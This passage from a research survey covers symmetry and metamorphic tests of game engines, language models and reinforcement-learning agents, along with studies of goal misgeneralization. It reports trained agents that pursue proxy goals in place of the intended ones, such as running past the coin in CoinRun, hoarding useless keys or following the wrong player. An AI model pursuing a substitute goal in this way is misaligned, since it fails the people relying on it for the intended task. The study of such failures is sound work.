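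Another demonstration uses Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns, numbered here from 0 to 6. The researchers fixed the first player's opening move and had two trained policies play the rest of the game. The second player won when the opening disc was in column 4 and lost when it was in column 2. These openings are mirror images, so at least one of the policies plays differently when the board is mirrored. The results alone don't show which player made a mistake. However, Connect Four is solved, and both openings lead to a draw with perfect play, so each player made a mistake in the game it lost.

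### How much easier?

In all these games, people decided which states were easier. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, have a program work this out for classical planning, in which every action has a known effect and a known cost and the aim is to reach a goal as cheaply as possible. The program splits the problem into parts, analyses each one, and adds up the results to get a number D(s, t) for a pair of states, such that

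D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t),

where h* is the cost of the cheapest plan. If D(s, t) is 3, the goal is at least 3 cheaper to reach from t than from s. If it is −2, reaching the goal from t may cost more, but by at most 2. Suppose in this second case that the policy's plan costs 10 from s and 13 from t. The cheapest plan from s costs at most 10, so the cheapest from t costs at most 12, and the policy's plan from t is too expensive. This catches faults that a plain comparison of easier and harder states would miss, since t may be the harder of the two.

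Their first method compares each test state with up to ten versions of it that differ in one detail. Their second stores the best cost bound found so far for every state and uses each new bound to improve the others. They tested neural-network policies in nine planning domains. In the Satellite domain, the first method showed that 42.7% of the test states were faulty, and the second showed that 52.7% were. Adding conventional search to the second method raised this to 58.1%, and all methods together reached 58.4%. In the Gripper domain, the first method found only 11.0%, while the best method found 84.1%.

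In these experiments, "faulty" includes any suboptimal plan. A policy that always reached the goal by a route slightly longer than necessary would have many faults, but they would be little evidence that it was pursuing a different goal.

Comparing outcomes matters even more for agents built on language models, because an agent can word a reply or order its steps in many acceptable ways. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gives such agents tasks like booking a flight or processing a return, then changes the request in ways that should leave the final state of the system the same. A program checks a flight booking by looking up whether the right passenger has a confirmed reservation. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 96.9% of its runs with the original requests and 88.1% with the most heavily changed ones. GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

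There were only twenty tasks, and both models are now old. The changed requests also contained irrelevant details and corrections partway through, so some of the drop may have come from harder tasks rather than different wording. A later section covers experiments that rename the parts of a planning task or reword a problem more strictly.

### Rotating a chessboard

Most chess positions don't have all eight symmetries of the square, because pawns move in only one direction and castling, a combined move of king and rook, is possible only from their original squares. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, any rotation or reflection gives an equivalent position.

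Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, generated 200,000 such positions, in which both sides had the same four pieces, and tested Leela Chess Zero on them. This engine combines a neural network with a search of possible continuations, and rates each position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. For each position, they applied seven board symmetries and recorded the largest difference in the ratings. It was more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions, more than 0.25 for 0.6%, and more than 0.5 for 0.09%. These percentages are based on the largest of several differences, so each individual rotation or reflection may have affected fewer positions.

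If two positions have the same true value and the engine's ratings differ by d, at least one rating is off by d/2 or more. So in the 0.6%, about 1,200 positions, the engine was wrong by more than 0.125 in at least one orientation, but the test can't identify which. Even when the two ratings agree, both may be wrong by the same amount.

The engine normally examined 400 positions, or "nodes", for each rating. Raising this to 1,600 nodes reduced the share of differences above 0.05 from 20.2% to 15.0%, and the share above 0.25 from 0.6% to 0.4%. Fluri and colleagues studied the effect of search in more detail with another check. They played the move the engine recommended and compared the engine's ratings before and after it, since a best move should hardly change the expected result. As the search grew from 400 to 3,200 nodes, the share of differences above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, and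 the share above 0.25 from 0.2% to 0.03%.

Testing random positions may miss the worst errors. When Fluri and colleagues used a program that repeatedly altered positions to increase the disagreement, the share of disagreements above 0.25 at 1,600 nodes rose from 0.4% to about 1%.

### Why Stockfish breaks the mirror

Stockfish, another engine much stronger than any human, showed similar inconsistencies. Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023), in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, tested version 15 on more than 40,000 positions. They reflected the board, swapped the two colours, replaced a piece with a better one, and played the engine's recommended move. They found deviations too large to ignore for each relation.

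Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced those results but objected to the test conditions. Many of the positions were random or otherwise unlike those in real games, and the engine had looked only ten half-moves ahead, five for each player. With realistic positions and deeper searches, the engine was much more consistent. For each position they studied, the differences disappeared beyond a certain depth.

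Stockfish's evaluations can be inconsistent under a colour swap even at considerable search depth. In a position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish at depth 20 gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns. After a colour swap, the evaluation should have been −0.66, because the advantage now belongs to Black, but Stockfish gave −2.17.

Martin and colleagues traced most of the discrepancies to the order in which the engine searches moves. Stockfish can't examine every line, so it skips or shortens those that look unpromising, and which ones it skips depends partly on what it has already examined. In a reflected position it searches the same moves in a different order, so it may spend its limited time on different lines. Martin and colleagues call this a feature of the engine's search, not a bug. This doesn't contradict Fluri and colleagues, because at least one of the two ratings is still wrong,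 but the shortcut that causes the error also lets the engine search much deeper in the same time.

Fluri and colleagues ran their own checks on two versions of Stockfish 15.1, one that rates positions with a neural network and one that uses rules written by people. They first adjusted the amount of search so that each version scored about half the points in at least 1,000 games against Leela. The table gives the share of positions in which the rating changed by more than 0.05 and, after the slash, by more than 0.25:

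| Check | Leela | Stockfish, neural network | Stockfish, written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 20.2% / 0.6% | 7.5% / 3.6% | 3.7% / 1.2% |
| Swap the colours | 0.4% / 0.01% | 25.0% / 4.7% | 16.4% / 1.4% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% / 0.05% | 11.1% / 2.8% | 15.6% / 1.7% |
| Play the recommended move | 19.5% / 0.2% | 25.6% / 5.1% | 17.0% / 1.6% |

Stockfish is quicker than Leela to treat a position as completely won or lost, which makes its differences larger, so the two engines' figures are not directly comparable. Even allowing for this, the percentages are hard to read as a measure of how strongly each engine aims at winning. All three were about equally good at winning. If differences above 0.05 measured the strength of that goal, Leela's would be weaker than Stockfish's when the board is rotated but far stronger when the colours are swapped.

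A violation proves that the engine made a mistake, but an engine can make mistakes while playing to win. It changes its attack when the defence changes, and this kind of adjustment distinguishes a goal from a fixed sequence of moves. The asymmetric shortcuts are heuristics it uses to pursue that goal.

Most small changes in a rating probably don't affect the choice of move, but some large ones do. In a position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. After that move, the engine's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0%. This was a mistake about how to win. Evidence of a different goal would look more like the corner-seeker's behaviour, such as an engine regularly keeping its queen when giving it up would win.

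### Six language models and the missing answers

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six language models to rate chess positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Each position was given as a line of text listing the pieces row by row. One test used 500 positions without pawns, each paired with a copy rotated by 180 degrees. The colours and the player to move stayed the same, so the two ratings should have been equal. The researchers counted a pair as consistent if the ratings were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

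Even by this lenient standard, all six models failed. The best, Grok 4.1 Fast, was consistent in 10.6% of the pairs and the worst, DeepSeek Chat, in 1.6%. But the average difference between the two ratings gives a misleading picture:

| Model | Average difference (centipawns) | Pairs in the average | Pairs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 627 | 48 | 452 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 726 | 87 | 413 |
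| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 | 50 | 450 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 997 | 32 | 468 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1,047 | 104 | 396 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2,531 | 366 | 134 |

The average includes only pairs in which the model gave both positions an ordinary rating. It excludes pairs in which the model declined to rate a position, the request failed, or the model reported a forced checkmate, which the prompt asked it to rate at about 30,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported a forced checkmate in 274 pairs, although a Stockfish search to depth 10 had found none in any of the positions.

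GPT-5.1 has by far the worst average because it usually gave two ordinary ratings, so its failures were included in the average. But it was consistent in 14 pairs, while DeepSeek Chat, whose average is less than half as large, was consistent in only 8. Grok was consistent in 53 pairs, more than any other model, but has the second-worst average. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of all pairs that were consistent, together with what happened in the rest. The same applies to a maze test, where a mouse that gets stuck in every difficult maze may look very efficient if the experimenter compares path lengths only in the mazes where it eats.

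The refusals suggest that the models misread the board before they could judge who was winning. Across the six models, 1,367 rotated positions received no rating, compared with 355 originals. In 1,324 of those cases, the model described a legal position as illegal or impossible, and in 818 it said that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour.

A half-turn reverses both the order of the rows in the text and the order of the squares within each row, while a left-right reflection reverses only the order within each row. On a separate set of reflected positions, GPT-5.1 was consistent in 73.2% of the pairs and DeepSeek Chat in 76.0%. Those positions still had their pawns, though, so the text layout may not account for the whole difference between the rotation and reflection results. In 223 of the 500 rotated pairs, castling was possible only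 in the original, so the two positions were only approximately equivalent. Hu and colleagues had kept only pairs that Stockfish rated within 80 centipawns of each other, so the castling mismatch can't explain differences of thousands of centipawns.

Five of the six models answered without reasoning first, and all of them date from 2025, so newer models that reason may do much better. The models also only rated positions and did not play. But a model that mistakenly sees two white kings in a rotated position would probably play that position badly too, even if it was trying to win.

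## Neural networks that respect symmetry by design or training

Leela and Stockfish rate some positions differently when the board is turned, although the true value stays the same. Designers can rule out such inconsistencies by building a symmetry into a neural network, or reduce them by training it on transformed examples. A network may also learn a symmetry from its data without either method. Experimenters need to know which of these happened, because it determines what they can learn from a symmetry test.

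### Sharing weights across rotations

A neural network consists of layers that compute weighted sums of their inputs, and training adjusts the weights. In a convolutional network, a layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. If the image moves two squares to the right, so does the layer's output, apart from effects at the edges.

This doesn't work for rotations. Suppose a filter responds wherever an open square has a wall on its right. After a quarter-turn anticlockwise, those walls are above their squares, and the filter misses them. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) solves this by applying every filter in all four orientations with the same weights. Each filter then produces four maps, one per orientation. When the image makes a quarter-turn, each map turns too and the maps change places, so the copy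 that detects walls above open squares now responds to the walls the original detected before the turn. Adding mirror images gives eight maps per filter.

They tested this on handwritten digits rotated to random angles. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 5.03% of them, while one with the four rotations built in and about as many weights misclassified 2.28%. The error rose to 3.21% when every layer discarded which rotated copy of a filter had responded, because later layers need that information to detect how the parts of a digit fit together.

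### Building a symmetry into a policy

A policy has to choose a different action when the maze turns, so its designer must specify how the actions change as well as the picture. Van der Pol and colleagues do this with a constraint on each layer. Let W be the layer's matrix of weights, L_g the matrix that applies transformation g to its input, and K_g the matrix that applies the matching transformation to its output. For every g in the chosen group of transformations, the weights must satisfy

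K_g W = W L_g.

If every layer meets this condition, and the functions between the layers preserve it, the whole network is equivariant. To find suitable weights, van der Pol and colleagues start from arbitrary ones and average over the |G| transformations in the group:

S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ K_g⁻¹ W L_g.

CartPole is the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Suppose a single layer receives only the pole's angle, which is positive when the pole leans right, and outputs one score for pushing the cart left and another for pushing it right. Its initial weights are 3 for left and 1 for right. A reflection reverses the sign of the angle and swaps the scores, which turns the weights (3, 1) into (−1, −3). The average of the two pairs is (1, −1). A layer that respects this symmetry must have opposite weights, so only one number has to be learned instead of two.

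Van der Pol and colleagues tested such networks on CartPole, on a seven-by-seven grid where the agent chases moving prey, and on the video game Pong. They built in reflection for CartPole, quarter-turns for the grid, and a top-bottom flip for Pong, which swaps "up" and "down". On all three, the constrained networks learned faster than ordinary ones. In Pong they also learned faster than two alternatives that used the same symmetry without constraining the weights. One flipped training examples at random, and the other ran each picture and its flipped copy through an ordinary network and averaged the two policies. The Pong runs covered only 15 million frames, compared with the usual 50 to 200 million, so they show an advantage early in training. In the game Breakout, the advantage was much smaller.

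### Training on turned boards

Training on transformed copies of the data is called data augmentation. It suits Go well because the rules are the same in all eight orientations of the board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used this symmetry. During training, it used all eight versions of each position. When searching for a move, it randomly rotated or reflected each position before the network evaluated it, so that biases towards particular orientations would average out.

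Its successor, AlphaZero, did neither, because it also had to learn chess and shogi, whose rules are not symmetric. It still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, winning 60 of 100 games. A program can therefore play Go at this level without explicitly using the game's symmetry, but the match doesn't measure how much using it helps, because the two programs also differed in other ways.

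Augmentation encourages a network to respect a symmetry but does not force it to. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) reports that an ordinary image classifier trained on pictures rotated by up to 180° either way still varied in accuracy between 85.0% and 86.5% across the four quarter-turns. This training also lowered its accuracy on upright pictures from 88.0% to 86.5%. A version with rotation symmetry built in scored between 88.4% and 88.6%.

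Designers can also train the network on the symmetric copies it handles worst. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports that AlphaZero rates positions poorly if its search skipped them during training. To fix this, the paper proposes training on each position together with the symmetric copy whose rating differs most from the original's. Fluri and colleagues used the same kind of disagreement to find errors in Leela. A low rate of these disagreements is much weaker evidence that a network's ratings are accurate if the network has been trained on them.

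### Measuring a learned symmetry

When the experimenter knows how the output should change, measuring equivariance is simple. Using L for the transformation of the input and K for that of the output, the error on an input x is

‖f(L[x]) − K[f(x)]‖².

For a policy in the turned maze, the equivariance error compares the probability of "left" with the probability of "up" in the original maze, and so on for the other moves. An exactly equivariant policy has an error of 0 on every input.

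Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how quickly this kind of mismatch grows as one begins to shift, rotate or shear a picture. Among 410 trained image classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to be more equivariant. Convolutional networks respected shifts no better than equally accurate vision transformers, which have no such symmetry built in. One reason is that layers that shrink an image can distort fine detail, which then no longer moves correctly with the picture. So a symmetry that is exact in the design may be only approximate in the finished network. All types of network were also less equivariant on images unlike their training data, such as medical scans.

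Hidden layers are harder to measure because nobody has specified how their outputs should change. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) shows that a wrong assumption about this change can make a measure badly misleading. The measure that Gruver and colleagues use rated an exactly equivariant network worst of four and an untrained one best. The untrained network's output hardly responded to any change in its input, so it looked stable under rotation.

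Schlesinger and colleagues instead check whether a layer's outputs for the original and transformed inputs determine each other, as exact equivariance requires. For large networks they use an approximation, centred kernel alignment, which compares the similarities between examples before and after the transformation. By this measure, augmentation made ordinary networks more consistent on most tasks, but not on colouring black-and-white pictures.

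A perfect score doesn't prove that the output changes in the right way. If a mouse makes the opposite of the correct move in every turned maze, its moves in the original and turned mazes still determine each other exactly, but it misses the cheese. When testing behaviour, the experimenter knows which move should replace which, and so should use the stricter measure.

### Do networks learn more than their examples?

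In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify objects given as sets of points in space. The networks needed only a few transformed copies of each object to learn to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of size. Combinations of these were harder to learn to ignore, and transformations that distort angles were harder still.

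The researchers also trained networks on small transformations and tested them on larger ones. The networks' classifications remained fairly stable outside the training range, so they had learned something more general than the copies in their training data. Their internal workings suggest how they generalized. To handle shifts, for example, a network focused on a single landmark point and used positions relative to it, which do not change when the whole object moves.

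Larger models can also learn about rotation without specialised layers. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tests whether the internal representations of models such as CLIP and DINOv3 distinguish a rotated object from its mirror image, as Shepard and Metzler's subjects had to. Gruver and colleagues further trained a large vision transformer, pretrained on other images, on the randomly rotated digits. It misread 1.14% of them, half as many as Cohen and Welling's network, although a later network with rotations built in misread only 0.68%.

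Researchers disagree about whether building in symmetry remains worthwhile as models grow. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes concerns that exact constraints make large networks harder to train and may prevent them from fully using more data. But *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found that, among networks that predict forces between atoms, equivariant ones gained more from both additional data and larger size.

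### Agents that learn what their controls do

*Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag et al., 2021) builds a different symmetry into agents that keep learning after training. Such an agent has a memory and receives its previous action and reward with each observation, so it can adapt its behaviour to a new environment while its weights stay fixed.

Without constraints, training may produce an agent that doesn't use this ability. In an example from Kirsch and colleagues, the first of two slot machines pays much better throughout training. The agent can learn always to choose the first machine, whatever rewards it receives, and will then do badly if the second pays better.

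Their symmetric learning agents replace each weight of an ordinary network with a small network that has its own memory. These small networks exchange messages and all follow the same learned rule, so none of them can specialise in the first observation or the second action. The agent has to learn from experience what each observation and action means, and shuffling the observations or actions leaves it with the same learning problem.

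Kirsch and colleagues trained symmetric and unconstrained agents on CartPole and two other control tasks, then shuffled the observations and actions. The symmetric agents did as well as before, while the unconstrained ones failed. This failure is more informative than the failure of a mouse whose policy is frozen when its controls are rewired, because the unconstrained agents had a memory and could have used the rewards they received to learn the new arrangement.

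In another experiment, agents in a grid world gained a point for touching a heart and lost one for touching a trap. The unconstrained agent learned to go straight to the heart, while the symmetric agent began each new life with rewards near zero and had to work out which object was good. When the researchers swapped the rewards, the symmetric agent learned the new values, but the unconstrained agent kept collecting hearts. The objects appeared in random places, so the unconstrained agent could not have been repeating a fixed route. It had apparently learned to pursue hearts as a proxy goal.

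### When passing tells us nothing

The CartPole layer with weights (1, −1) shows why a built-in symmetry makes the matching test uninformative. The layer gives "left" the higher score when the pole leans right and "right" the higher score when it leans left, so it always drives the cart out from under the pole and the pole falls. Because the two responses are mirror images, the layer still passes the reflection test at every angle. Training should reverse the signs of the weights, but the layer would pass both before and after. Park and colleagues write that the constraint ensures equivariance "for any choice of network weights".

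A mouse whose network has all eight symmetries of the square built in cannot become a corner-seeker or a move-repeater, but it can still become a distance-reducer or seek the red mark. The design excludes every rule that the eight symmetries could expose, so testing the mouse with them can reveal at most a programming error. If only the rotations are built in, the mouse can also become a wall-follower, which a reflection can expose. Cohen and Welling similarly say that augmenting the training data helps an equivariant network only if the augmentation includes transformations that are not already built in.

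The guarantee holds only if the whole system is equivariant. Van der Pol and colleagues also built networks with equivariant early layers and ordinary later ones, and Park and colleagues put an unconstrained network in front of an equivariant one. Either combination could fail a symmetry test. An ordinary network can still be part of an equivariant system. For example, averaging its policy over a picture and its flipped copy, as in the Pong comparison, makes the resulting policy equivariant.

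If an agent passes a rotation test after training on rotated copies, the simplest explanation is that its training covered those rotations. Santos-Escriche and colleagues showed experimentally that such an agent may also handle rotations outside the training range, but a mouse that seeks the red mark could generalise in the same way. A rotation test would therefore reveal little about AlphaGo Zero, which trained on all eight orientations of the Go board. It would reveal more about AlphaZero, which trained without such copies, although its self-play games may have included similar positions in several orientations.

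Passing a symmetry test is therefore informative about an agent's rule only if the symmetry was neither built into the agent nor covered in training. Suppose a mouse that can learn within an episode has trained with its controls rotated and reflected in all eight ways. The experimenter can still test it on the other 16 of the 24 ways to match four commands to four directions.

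## Game-playing agents when the goal is moved away from its usual cue

Researchers have found many trained agents that go to the wrong place when the goal is moved away from something that always accompanied it in training, such as a wall, a corner or a colour. These tests did not rotate or reflect anything. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a neural network to make actions that led to reward more likely.

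Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. Their formal definition requires the agent to earn low reward in the changed environment, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define "low". In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. They provisionally count an agent as capable if a little further training would be enough for it to achieve that goal.

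### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game where a character starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still skilfully reached the end of the level, but usually without collecting the coin.

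An agent that runs to the end may touch the coin by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin less often, so the coin may have had some influence. In Shah and colleagues' replication, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward.

To test whether the agent was heading for the end wall or simply going right, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Like the corner-seeker, the agent gets around obstacles, so getting as far right as possible counts as a proxy goal. The network has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall, whether or not a coin was visible, so the two parts of the network had learned different substitutes for the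 coin.

Varying the coin's position a little during training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every level, but only within the last fifth of the level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

Moving the coin creates a cue conflict. A left-right reflection would also have exposed the rule "go right", because the coin would then be at the left end. It would not have exposed an agent heading for the wall, since the wall would still be next to the coin. An agent that got stuck in a mirrored level might also just be confused by the unfamiliar picture, whereas an agent that clears every obstacle and runs past the coin can clearly still play.

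### Cheese in the corner and too many keys

Agents in the cheese maze needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner and enlarged the region from one training run to the next. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. As with the corner-seeker, any rotation or reflection that moves the top-right corner could have exposed this reliance.

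In another game, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest. Only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the proportions. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the on-screen inventory. (A later section describes a similar test, in which a language model encounters a useless key.)

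This experiment changed the usefulness of the keys rather than their positions. Rotating or reflecting a maze keeps the numbers of keys and chests the same, so no such symmetry could have revealed the problem.

Shah and colleagues found a similar fault just by letting an agent play for longer. Their agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem. Here too, rotating the grid would not have exposed the fault, because the monsters would still have been there for the first 25 steps.

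### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so that its location could not serve as a cue. They then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting those in which the line blocked the way to the gem. This test is a cue conflict between the colour and shape of the original object. Rotations and reflections leave an object's colour unchanged, so they could not have revealed this preference.

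Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two objects, lines and gems, had not been equally visible. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained more than 1,000 agents in it.

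Most of the first 100 agents, which had trained on a yellow line, preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem. The 100 agents differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the network's initial weights and the training levels.

The way the agent receives colours largely explains this. It sees each picture as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either of those channels, and which one it learns to rely on is arbitrary. In mazes with a black background, an agent's choice between a green line and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore a preference for one colour channel.

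Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining good at the task. Testing one agent may therefore reveal little about another agent from the same training procedure.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape tended to matter more than colour. They trained 108 agents to find one object, or first one object and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent chooses A over B as

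1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This suggests the agents had fairly consistent preferences, even though their training had never required them to choose between two objects. Agents trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first. An experimenter who knows only the most recent training goal may therefore leave the agent's actual goal off the list of candidates.

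### Training on the levels with the most regret

In all these cases, the training levels did too little to separate the intended goal from a substitute. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity". In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, there were too few distinguishing levels, where a policy optimal for the proxy goal can fall short on the true goal.

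Their remedy is to train on the levels in which the agent does worst compared with what is possible. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return and the maximum is over all policies π′. In the nine-square training mazes, the corner-seeker's regret is 0, but in the turned maze it is 0.73. A second program, called the adversary, selects levels with high regret. It would keep selecting mazes like the turned one until the mouse learned to go to the cheese.

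A policy can respond differently to each level, so some policy is optimal in all of them, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. In theory, then, if training gets within ε of this minimum, the resulting policy's regret is at most ε in every level. This guarantee covers only levels the adversary can select, and it assumes the rewards in those levels are correct.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, there were usually 3 keys and 10 chests, but sometimes 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten and compared three training methods:

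- Domain randomization draws levels at random from a fixed mixture.
- Robust prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on those.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels.

Domain randomization needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish mazes, so the 2% that largely fixed the problem in CoinRun is not a general threshold. In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less.

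ACCEL was robust in all three kinds of maze at every share tested, as long as a separate program calculated the best possible return exactly. Without such a program, the researchers estimated it as the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. This worked badly with keys and chests, where an agent rarely gets a high return by luck when chests are scarce. The estimated regret was then misleading, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization.

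Rotating the mazes would expose an agent that has learned to seek the corner but not one that has learned to seek the dish, because the dish would stay under the cheese, like the red mark in the earlier example. The adversary doesn't require information about which proxy the agent has learned, as long as it can find levels where that proxy leads to high regret.

### Making Atari games easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on Atari video games and tested them on modified versions, most of them easier. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height by watching the opponent. To break this link, the researchers made the opponent stand still after each return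 until the agent had hit the ball.

A lazy opponent is easier to beat, so an agent that watched only the ball would play at least as well against it. If the agent's score falls, it must have depended on something other than the ball. A lower score against a faster opponent would have been hard to interpret, because the agent might have tracked the ball well but been unable to keep up. The relaxation tests of game-playing policies in an earlier section use the same reasoning.

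The table gives typical scores before and after a change, for agents trained with two standard methods, PPO and IMPALA, and for people:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
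| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The human study covered 15 games, each with one change, and its final analysis included 128 participants. Their average scores rose in 13 games and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Even IMPALA, the standard method least affected by the changes, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

Delfosse and colleagues chose the 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often simplifications cause failures in general. Some simplifications raised scores. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stood still, the score of an agent trained with another method, DQN, rose from about 59,000 to 235,000.

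The participants also played the changed game last, after 25 to 30 minutes of the original, and could learn as they played, while the agents had no further training. In Pong, PPO's score fell steeply, but only to about the level at which people had started.

Removing the enemies from Seaquest or Kangaroo also removes the points for defeating them, so part of the drop in score comes from having fewer points to earn. The scores of zero in Kangaroo are still informative, because the player can also earn points by collecting fruit and reaching the baby kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues observe that agents prioritize fighting enemies over rescuing the baby, which resembles collecting keys instead of opening chests.

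The researchers call a change a simplification if it should not lower people's scores. An agent that fails after such a change probably didn't fail because the game got harder, but it may have failed because the game looked unfamiliar. For example, an agent that has learned to cross the road may still fail if it has never seen a stationary car. The evidence is stronger for Pong, where the researchers suspected a specific shortcut and disabled it. Further controlled changes could help with the other games, and *JAXtari* (2026) offers a version of the Atari benchmark that is easier to modify.

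A top-bottom reflection would not have exposed the Pong shortcut, because the opponent would still follow the ball. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) compares how trained Pong agents represent a position and its mirror image, but mirroring keeps the ball and the opponent's paddle at matching heights. A Pong network with this symmetry built in could therefore still learn to watch the opponent. A reflection would not have revealed the failures in Freeway, Kangaroo or Seaquest either, since a mirrored game has the same moving cars and enemies.

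### Changes that come close to a symmetry

A few of the Atari changes were close to symmetries. In Boxing, Delfosse and colleagues swapped the positions of the two fighters. IMPALA's score stayed at 94, while PPO's fell from 99 to 57 and DQN's from 92 to 47. In Fishing Derby, where two players compete for fish, they swapped the fish on the player's side with those on the opponent's. PPO's score fell from 41 to −98, while IMPALA's fell only from 34 to 27. The swaps therefore showed that PPO and DQN depended on position much more than IMPALA did.

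Changing a colour relabels the game without altering its rules or movements. When the player's boxer was changed to red, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1. A PPO agent that received only the outlines of objects scored 96 both before and after the change. The ordinary agent had probably used colour to recognise its own boxer, so its failure is poor evidence that it had stopped trying to win.

Shah and colleagues tested the same agent with both a reflection and a cue conflict. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had learned to do so by following another player that knew the order. When they replaced this player with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and did much worse than a random policy, although it could observe the penalties it was receiving. When they instead flipped its observations vertically, it got stuck near the top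 of the map. Only the cue conflict showed that the agent was pursuing the wrong goal, because the reflection removed the skill it needed to pursue any goal.

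## A language-model agent in rotated and reflected mazes

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, in reflected and rotated mazes. It navigated them about as well as the originals, unlike the agent that Shah and colleagues tested with a flipped map. This experiment is the most direct test of a language model with the transformations described so far. The model got its goal from instructions rather than from reward in a game, so the open question was whether its moves tracked that goal or depended on directions and positions.

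### A maze written as text

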